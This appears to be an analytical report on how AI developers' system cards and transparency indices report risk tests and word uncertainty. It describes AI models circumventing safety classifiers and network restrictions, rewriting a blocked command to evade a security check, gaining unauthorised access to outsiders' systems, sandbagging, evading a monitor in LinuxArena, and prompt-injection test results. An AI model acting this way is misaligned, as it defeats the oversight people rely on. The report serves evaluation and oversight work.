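Three times as many companies published test results on their models' capabilities as on their risks. Wan and colleagues attribute this to incentives: good capability results help sell a model, while risk results may help someone sue. The gap between listing risks and reporting tests of them fits this explanation, since naming a risk commits a company to very little. Timing accounts for some of the gap, because the indicator requires results at release and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was published late.

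The last row of the table also bears on the capability results. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers, in which case its score overstates its ability. None of the 12 companies that published capability scores stated how large this effect was.

Another indicator requires companies to name the outside bodies that evaluated the model before release. Wan and colleagues don't say how many companies met it, but the scores for individual companies imply that only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, did.

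An overall score can also mislead readers who care about dangerous abilities, because it can hide a poor result on risk. Google scored 41 in total and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI met three of the five risk indicators and Google met only one. Reed and colleagues also found Google's report the thinnest of the three they examined.

The Index scores companies, so it measures their cards only indirectly. Seven of the 13 companies wrote reports for the Index that addressed each indicator. All 13 could respond to their provisional scores, which raised the average by nearly ten points. A company could therefore earn a point for information that a reader of its card would not find. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same search. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers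 had missed, and an ordinary reader without their training or checklist would miss more.

One benefit of the special format is that companies often admitted to withholding information. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic's entries describe the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged not disclosing it for 33. Google did so for 30 and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that details of its training data would help someone poison it. In earlier years, companies often left such entries blank.

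### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41. Some of the drop reflects companies disclosing less, but the researchers also changed the questions and the set of companies they scored.

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked, and nine stayed the same. Many of the reworked ones are stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

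Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that write their own reports tend to score about twice as high as those that don't, partly because they disclose information nobody else could have found.

Comparing only the nine companies in both editions removes one of these complications. Seven scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell by 29 points, and the French company Mistral, which fell by 37. IBM rose by 31 and Writer by 16. The average for the nine fell from about 55 to 49. The rest of the 17-point drop in the overall average came from changes in which companies were scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, while the five companies that left had averaged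 more than 60 the year before.

That leaves a fall of about six points among the returning companies, and stricter questions could account for all of it. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a fact are better evidence that some companies became less open, though they don't show by how much. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 also described how the company enforced its usage rules, and Wan and colleagues found much less on this in the card for o3.

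### Outside testers and developers on their own limits

*Audit Cards* scores how well a report discusses its limitations, which neither STREAM nor the 2025 Index does. It surveys 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, and scores each from 0 to 2 on nine items. A 1 means minimal coverage of the item and a 2 means comprehensive coverage.

Limitations had the highest average of the nine, at 1.30. Eight reports discussed them comprehensively, ten minimally and two not at all. The lowest averages were for the testers' access to the model and their other resources (0.35) and for the integrity of the process (0.15). Integrity covers how the testers were chosen, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Only three reports addressed it, mostly in connection with the people who provided human scores for comparison. No report gave a date when its findings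 would go out of date.

Reports by outside testers got full marks for limitations more often than reports by developers. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside testers (the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the UK and US government AI institutes), and five of those got full marks. Three of the 13 developers' reports did, all of them long research papers. The survey also includes five documents that it labels as cards, for Claude 3, Llama 3, Gemma 2, o1 and o3-mini. All five got a 1, although Meta's paper on Llama 3 got full marks.

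This could be partly luck, because there are so few documents and the scale is so coarse, but it is still what one would expect. Outside testers have good reason to say when they had too little time or access, because otherwise readers will blame them for whatever they missed. Developers have less reason to point out weaknesses in tests that support their own releases.

The survey gave the o1 card a middling mark, apparently because OpenAI discussed limits on what it could test, such as the need to avoid classified information, but not the important weaknesses of its procedures. The paper on Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, got full marks for discussing its prompting methods, how well the results carried over to other languages, and whether others could reproduce them. Limits of the kind OpenAI discussed are easier to admit because they come from outside the company.

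Scores also vary among documents from the same developer. Four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44 on the two-point scale. The lowest-scoring document was a card and the highest-scoring was a research paper, so the type of document may affect the score as much as the company that wrote it.

### When a high score passes for good evidence

All of these checklists score what developers report, not the quality of their tests. McCaslin and colleagues say so at the start of their standard. *Audit Cards* gives the full score of 2 for review to a report that says nobody reviewed the work and explains why. That is the right rule for measuring openness, but anyone who sees only the score may assume that a review took place.

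Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their website collects about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and flags what is missing from each result, such as the settings needed to repeat the test. It also gives every benchmark a completeness score, the share of 28 pieces of information that the system could find about it. They describe the main limitation of this score as "adequacy not rigor". They assign no grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness, and aim only to let readers see what a report leaves out.

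Low scores here may partly reflect information the software missed, as with the automated counts of Hugging Face cards. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three items out of 28. But most of the descriptive information comes from a separate collection, and the system had a matching entry there for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks, so it probably had no description of the median benchmark.

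Even when a developer's card reports a test in full, another organisation may get a different score. According to other results from the website, only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

IBM was more open than any of its competitors, scoring 95 on the Transparency Index, but complete answers can still provide little useful evidence. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples they had supplied. For the indicator on risk tests, IBM received the point for listing scores on seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, with a note that high scores are good. IBM didn't say what score would be safe or how other models do, so a customer would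 struggle to decide anything from these numbers. The scores are also for Granite 3.0, while the Index assessed the later Granite 3.3.

The same could happen under STREAM, a more demanding standard. Suppose a developer gives its model a difficult virology test once, with a one-line prompt and no tools, and the model does badly. If the developer reports all of this exactly, along with a sample question, a confidence interval and the scores of human experts, the report would meet most of STREAM's criteria. But the low score would be almost no evidence of what a determined person with better tools could get from the model. Someone who read the full report would notice the one-line prompt and discount the result, but someone who saw only that the report had met 20 of 23 criteria would probably trust the test more than a rigorous one with a sloppy write-up.

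## How residual uncertainty is worded

The same test results can support several quite different statements about the doubt that remains. Developers use a few stock phrases in recent cards. A developer may write that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, that it is taking the precaution of treating the model as dangerous, that the model does not cross a threshold, that monitoring found no instances of some behaviour, or that a risk is "low". These phrases make different claims about the evidence and differ in who has to prove what.

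*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and companion policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the stronger documents, an outsider can follow the steps from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard and a decision to release. The comparison is a close reading without counts, so it can't show how often developers use each phrase.

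### When the developer cannot tell

"Cannot rule out" implies that the developer looked for evidence that the model lacks an ability and did not find enough. According to Samadi, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it could not rule this out, so it released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3. Under this approach, the protections stay until the developer can show that the model lacks the ability.

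A developer can write that it "cannot rule out" an ability whether it puts the chance at 2% or 90%, so readers can't tell from the phrase how likely the ability is.

After repeated unclear results, a developer may adopt a standing assumption that its models have a dangerous capability. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic discusses a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic writes that "it is difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses this threshold. It has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having this ability, and it notes that the new model is more capable than they are and applies the same protections.

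The test results look stronger than that wording suggests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. It did badly on another test, which involves designing DNA that gets past the screening done by DNA synthesis companies, but Anthropic doubts that this test predicts much about real viruses and plans to drop it. Anthropic concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold, but in the card's executive summary it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities".

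Depending on the page, the card says that the model has the ability, that it may have it, or that it is being treated as having it. The safeguards are the same in each case, and the differences probably don't matter for the release. But they matter to a health ministry that wants to know whether AI models now have this ability, perhaps because it expects a rival developer to release a similar model without safeguards.

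Precautions also reduce the need to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that once it has the right protections in place, it may spend less time discussing that question. This is a sensible use of its staff's time, but outsiders lose a measurement they can't easily make themselves.

Anthropic does not always assume that a model has a dangerous ability when a test result is unclear. It also tested a version of the model without safeguards on running online influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. These reasons are fair, and a biological weapon could do far more damage than a propaganda campaign. But Anthropic assumed the ability for weapons and not for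 manipulation, and a reader could not have predicted either decision from the wording alone.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities, the highest in its safety policy. On 1 September, it assigned the model that level. Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

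Two explanations would fit those statements. OpenAI might have run further tests in August that settled the question. Or it might have had much the same evidence on both dates and decided that doubt was enough to justify the rating, in which case "Critical" in September means little more than "cannot rule out" did in August. The difference matters to someone who defends a hospital's computers, because only new test results would be a reason to think the model more dangerous than it seemed in early August. To explain such a change properly, a developer has to give the date and result of whatever it learned between the two statements.

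### "Does not cross the threshold"

Developers are more definite about some abilities. Anthropic writes, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Google likewise stated that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its Critical Capability Levels. Samadi points out that this claim is meaningful only alongside a separate report that defines the levels.

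The wording implies that the evidence settled the matter, but it doesn't state how far the model is from the threshold or how sure the developer is. It also shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 is mixed. The company asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, which supports the verdict.

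A planning exercise supports Anthropic's judgement less well. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, worked out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario. Five teams is a small sample, and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders. Still, CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists, and this is some evidence that it can replace ordinary ones. In the executive summary, Anthropic says it holds its judgement "with some uncertainty", a wording that fits the evidence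 better than "determined".

The evidence behind the phrase can also change while the phrase stays the same. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI research dangerously. According to the Opus 5 card, by July 2026 the model exceeded the best human performance on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic stopped counting the tests as evidence of safety. It still concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold, now mainly because staff who worked with the model every day did not find it close to replacing them.

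That may well be better evidence than the old tests, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic does give one threshold for Mythos 5.1. It expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on a test of diagnosing real engineering problems from the company's own records, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. This comes close to stating what result would change the conclusion, which Reed and colleagues found missing from the reports of 2025.

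METR, an outside tester, worded its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 more cautiously. In a statement printed in the card, it called its assessment preliminary and said the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A footnote adds that METR had not set out to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes METR's findings as "consistent with" its own assessment. That is accurate, but someone who reads only the summary will think METR's conclusion is firmer than METR intended.

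### What "no instances" can show

Anthropic monitors the use of its models by its own staff and in tests. For Mythos 5.1, it reports that this monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), overtly malicious actions, or long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The strength of this evidence depends on what would have counted as an instance, how many cases the monitoring covered, and how reliably it could detect such behavior.

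A card's summary can make a broader claim than its body. In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". In the body, it limits the claim to "overtly" malicious actions and "long-horizon strategic" evasion. These qualifiers matter because Anthropic also describes attempts by Opus 5 to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions, which many readers would call oversight evasion.

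The newer card describes a clearer case, in which a faulty security check was blocking the model's commands and the model rewrote one so that the check would not recognise it. Anthropic discloses this but doesn't count it as strategic evasion, presumably because the model was only trying to finish its task. The distinction is reasonable, but the card's figure of zero for strategic evasion depends on it.

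Even a perfectly defined zero has limits, and these can be worked out. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

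p ≈ 3/n.

If a tester sees no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. This figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound, given by what statisticians call the rule of three.

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports several counts of zero along with the totals they are out of, all from tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that Fable 5.1 read. The browser tests ran with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

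| Test | Successful attacks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, weaker attacker | 0 of 369 requests | 0.8% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 0 of 2,826 requests | 0.1% |
| Browser, counted by attempt | 0 of 1,100 attempts | 0.3% |
| Browser, counted by scenario | 0 of 110 scenarios | 2.7% |

The last two rows come from the same test, in which the attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. That gives 1,100 trials if the attempts are independent. But if attacks tend to all fail in a scenario where one fails, the effective number of independent trials is closer to 110, and the bound is about ten times as high. The coding tests have the same problem, since all the requests came from 40 scenarios.

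The zero attack success rates in coding also cover only the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. When a request looked like hacking, a classifier passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the weaker attacker, this happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts overall. Anthropic reports all these figures, so readers can see that the zero applies to a small and unusual share of requests.

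The claim about monitoring is harder to assess because Anthropic reports the monitoring results as percentages without totals. It says the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual responses by the model). That would be fewer than 100 cases in a million completions, or fewer than 10,000 in a hundred million.

Readers can estimate a minimum for the total number of completions from the card. Anthropic says that erratic but fairly harmless behaviour appeared in less than 0.001% of completions, and it describes at least four instances. If the percentage comes from a simple count, four instances imply more than 400,000 completions. Seeing no strategic deception in 400,000 independent completions would put its rate below about 1 in 130,000. The true total may be much larger, which would make the finding more reassuring, but Anthropic's wording doesn't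 let readers calculate by how much.

But monitoring doesn't catch everything. If it catches only a share d of cases, the chance that a completion produces a case that the monitoring catches is p × d, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d).

One of Anthropic's tests gives a rough idea of d. In LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task on a computer system without a monitor noticing. With its visible reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed 22% of the time against a monitor that used the same model as Anthropic's main monitoring, so the monitor caught at most 78% of attempts in that setting. If d is 0.78, the bound for 400,000 completions rises only slightly, to about 1 in 104,000. Behaviour that monitoring rarely recognises is a bigger concern. If monitoring catches one case in a hundred, the bound is about 1 in 1,300, and if it catches none, clean completions give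 no bound, however many there are.

A search can also miss cases because it leaves out some of the data. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber tests. It later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A better monitor would not have found this incident, because it would not have received those transcripts either. The scan found three of the four known cases, but four is too few for a good estimate, and a fifth may still turn up.

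Completions may also be the wrong unit, because a model that deceives its users over a week does so across many responses. If a typical task takes 100 completions, then 400,000 completions cover only 4,000 tasks, and the bound per task is 0.075% even with perfect detection.

To judge a statement that monitoring "did not find any instances" of a behaviour, a reader needs to know how many completions and separate tasks the monitoring covered, what share of all use they represent, and an estimate of d, the share of instances that the monitor flags. A developer can measure d by planting known examples of the behaviour and counting how many the monitor flags. Publishing these numbers would not obviously help an attacker, except possibly when d is low.

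Anthropic says that some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and considers this an inherent limit of testing how models behave. For example, to show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need three million independent tasks in which it doesn't occur and a monitor that misses nothing.

### "Low" and "very low"

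A risk rating combines everything the developer knows, including test results, safeguards and its guesses about what it has missed. Because it covers so much, it is the most useful phrase for a busy reader but also the hardest to check. Samadi warns that people may remember a risk label and forget the method behind it.

Anthropic has kept rating the risk from misaligned models "very low" even as it judged that the risk had risen, so the label alone hides the change. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It gave the same rating for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, but this time compared the risk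 with that of models before Mythos Preview.

By Anthropic's own account, the risk had therefore increased, although the label had not changed. The added clause was more informative than the label, but without a definition of "very low", a reader can't tell whether the increase was trivial or brought the risk close to the top of the category.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents that led the company to change this rating. On 30 July, six days after the date on the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported the first three break-ins. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's 14 August risk report raised the rating to "low". The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept that rating on 1 September, as did Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 later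 that month. The rating had therefore changed before Opus 5.5 was released, though a reader who compared only the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cards might attribute the change to the newer model.

Anthropic says it raised the rating in the September card to reflect greater uncertainty after the incidents, although it believed "our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". It gives no probability for either rating in this explanation.

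Doubt about an argument can raise the estimated risk even if the argument hasn't changed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's reasoning is sound and 5% if it is badly flawed. If the company is 99% sure of its reasoning, the overall chance is about 0.15%. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.59%, about four times as high. The figures are invented, but they show why it was reasonable for the company to move the label after learning that it had overlooked something.

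Most readers will miss the distinction between how likely a harm is and how confident the developer is in that estimate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the incidents were behind the new rating, but its headline presents the change simply as a rise in risk. A developer could avoid this by rating likelihood and confidence separately.

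The same risk report revised an earlier rating. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its filters for blocking help with known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the risk in February as "low", though it published "very low" at the time. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had done any harm, but wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Few developers state the lesson of a mistake so plainly, and the admission gives readers reason to be somewhat more doubtful of any "very low" rating.

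Outside reviewers have also questioned the wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". METR had access to some unpublished material and still concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion is about the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. Without a definition of "very low", METR and Anthropic could also agree on the probability but disagree about whether the term fits.

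### Scales that tie words to numbers

Other fields have had this problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence community both publish scales that give a range of probabilities for each phrase:

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence community |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
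| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest step on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists use different scales, so the same term can stand for different probabilities. An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale but "unlikely" on the climate scale. Each field uses its terms consistently within its own reports, whereas "low" can't be assumed to mean the same thing across different developers' cards.

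The IPCC and the US directive also both separate likelihood from confidence. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The US directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Under either system, Anthropic could have kept its estimate of the risk in August and lowered its stated confidence.

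Developers could not adopt these scales unchanged, because neither distinguishes well among small probabilities. A 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 200,000 chance call for very different responses, but both fall in the IPCC's lowest category. Drug leaflets in the European Union use a more suitable scale, on which a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. Anthropic does something similar in its September card, pairing "rare" with less than 0.01% of completions and "very rare" with less than 0.001%.

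A definition would also need to state the event and the period. Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" for Opus 5 and the risk of "catastrophic harm", which is presumably narrower, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The period matters because a 1% chance over the life of a model is much less worrying than a 1% chance every month.

When a phrase expresses uncertainty without a number, people who agree on the phrase may mean different probabilities by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent describes an official estimate from 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

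Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers interpret probability phrases as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities the phrases in sentences from an IPCC report were meant to convey. Their answers varied widely and differed from the official meanings even when they had the scale in front of them. The answers also depended partly on their views about climate change. A later study by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries found that readers generally placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the range beside the phrase brought them nearer to the intended meaning.

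The volunteers were members of the public reading about the climate, so the results may not carry over to specialists reading about AI. If they do, many readers will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the developer had in mind, and those who already distrust AI companies will probably assume an even higher one. Developers can easily remedy this by printing the range every time, as in "low (between 0.1% and 1% a year)".

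### Where no defensible number exists

A developer might reply that it has no probability range to publish. Nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI model, so there is no past rate on which to base an estimate. Anthropic's rating rests on several claims, such as that its models are unlikely to be very good at hiding what they do, and nobody knows how to combine these claims into one probability. Two careful people on its staff could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. If the company published a figure of 0.4%, journalists would repeat it without its qualifications, and it would look like a measurement.

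These are good reasons not to print a single figure, but weaker reasons to leave the words undefined. Intelligence analysts have to choose a range even for events that have never happened before. A range can be very wide, and a developer whose staff disagree by a factor of a hundred can say so, which would be more informative than "low". The label also has some effect on decisions inside the company, so somebody there must have at least a rough idea of what would change it.

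When developers have no basis for even a wide range, comparisons and reasons are better than adjectives alone. Others can use evidence to dispute the claim that a risk is "higher than for previous models", and nobody needs to know the absolute risk to make it. Developers can also describe exactly what evidence is missing. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, the model used a flaw in a partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, and the partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner ran Opus 5 only after fixing the flaw, so Anthropic says it has no evidence on what Opus 5 would have done in that situation.

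## Critical readings of single cards

Some outsiders read one card, or a handful, in full and dispute its claims. They can check whether the results support the developer's conclusion and whether the summary matches the body, which a checklist of contents mostly can't show. But these criticisms depend heavily on the reader's judgment, so it helps to check them against the cards.

### Strong scores and a missing argument

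Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their models' dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do on safety. For each company, he looked for reasoning that connected the reported results to the claim that a model was safe enough, and mostly found none.

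His first example is OpenAI's report on o3. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this, so by OpenAI's own account, o3 had not yet crossed the threshold.

The evidence came from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing good models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outscored human experts.

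Someone who saw only those results would probably guess that o3 was over the threshold. One good reason to think otherwise may be that growing a virus takes practical skills that no written test measures, and a model that can explain why an experiment failed might still be unable to talk a beginner through doing it. But OpenAI didn't give this reason or any other. It didn't explain how it used test scores to estimate how much o3 would help a novice, or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

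A knowledge test is most useful for ruling an ability out, because a model that fails it is unlikely to be much help to anyone. If a model passes, the developer has to base its reassurance on something else and should say what that is. Stein-Perlman doesn't claim to have shown that o3 was dangerous, only that the results "certainly don't seem to rule it out", which seems right.

He finds the same gap in the cyber results. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Yet its Deep Research tool had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed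 two of the three.

Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, and objects only that the company gave no threshold.

He also noticed that a later release omitted an earlier warning. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, had become too easy and that it could "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". With Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold on this test but didn't repeat the warning, so readers who hadn't seen the earlier document wouldn't know to discount the result.

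No company replied in the discussion under the post. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a high score overstates how useful the model would be in practice. But the same commenter couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic had judged Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4, to be possibly dangerous. The argument about the tests is reasonable, but a developer should make it in its own report, where experts can dispute it.

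Reed and colleagues found the same gap when they applied STREAM to these companies' reports, so this part of the criticism has support beyond one reader's impression.

### Was Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested below its full ability?

The second complaint is about elicitation. Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks written by METR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, and its predecessor, usually called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had previously measured a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.

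The two testers' results for the same model therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the gap that Anthropic found between its two models. METR's figure is for the older model, so this comparison does not directly measure what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do under METR's methods. Stein-Perlman infers that Anthropic's methods understated what both models could do. If so, the newer model would probably have scored well above 0.24 with better methods.

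Anthropic noted in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there might be a good reason for the difference. Different time limits or hardware could also explain it. Still, something about the method cut the score by more than half, and readers could not tell from Anthropic's report what it was.

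The number of attempts can matter even more. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task in its test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

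1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.15 and eight attempts, this is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 0.73. (These are illustrative numbers, and DeepMind's score may not have been a simple success rate.)

Which figure is more informative depends on how much time and effort a failed attempt wastes. A programmer can run eight versions of some code and keep the one that works, so the higher figure is closer to the model's real usefulness. Someone who loses a month in the laboratory with each failed attempt benefits much less from the seven extra attempts. A card could easily report both figures. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a model that passes a task 10% of the time "can likely be easily improved", but then reported results with one.

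Stein-Perlman's most extreme example is from Meta, which had used a low score to rule out dangerous cyber abilities. Other researchers repeated one set of the tests with better elicitation and raised the score from 5% to 100%. He says the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's reasoning was still wrong.

He describes these examples as "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that developers sometimes badly underestimate their models. They are much weaker support for his wider claim that reported abilities are generally substantially lower than true ones, because nobody outside the companies can count the cases where the elicitation was good.

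### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined a single card more systematically. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) summarises a comparison, led by Michael Riegler, of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team assessed how open the documentation was and how much of it an outsider could verify, but did not test the models.

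Its main finding is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others need a very large computing budget or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers.

Restricted access to the model explains part of this. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, but it passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its index of tests. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface (API) got a refusal instead. They had to either count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer, and neither choice reproduces a Mythos 5 score.

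A result that nobody can reproduce may still be correct, and sometimes a reader can do without it. Anthropic reports four tests of factual knowledge, one using its own private set of questions and three from outside the company. Mythos 5 beat every earlier Claude model on the private set and on one of the outside tests, so a sceptic could ignore the private set and still see an improvement.

Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It says Anthropic gives more information than either company about how its models compare with competitors' models and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions in training. Simula also says Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Both claims about contamination can be true if Anthropic's earlier cards disclosed much more about it than the other companies' cards did.

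One of the comparisons with competitors is especially useful because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, ran it instead of Anthropic. They tested models from several developers on the same 173 scenarios, and models from three companies scored the results. Mythos 5 was roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best behaviour on nearly every measure.

### Regressions and the summary above them

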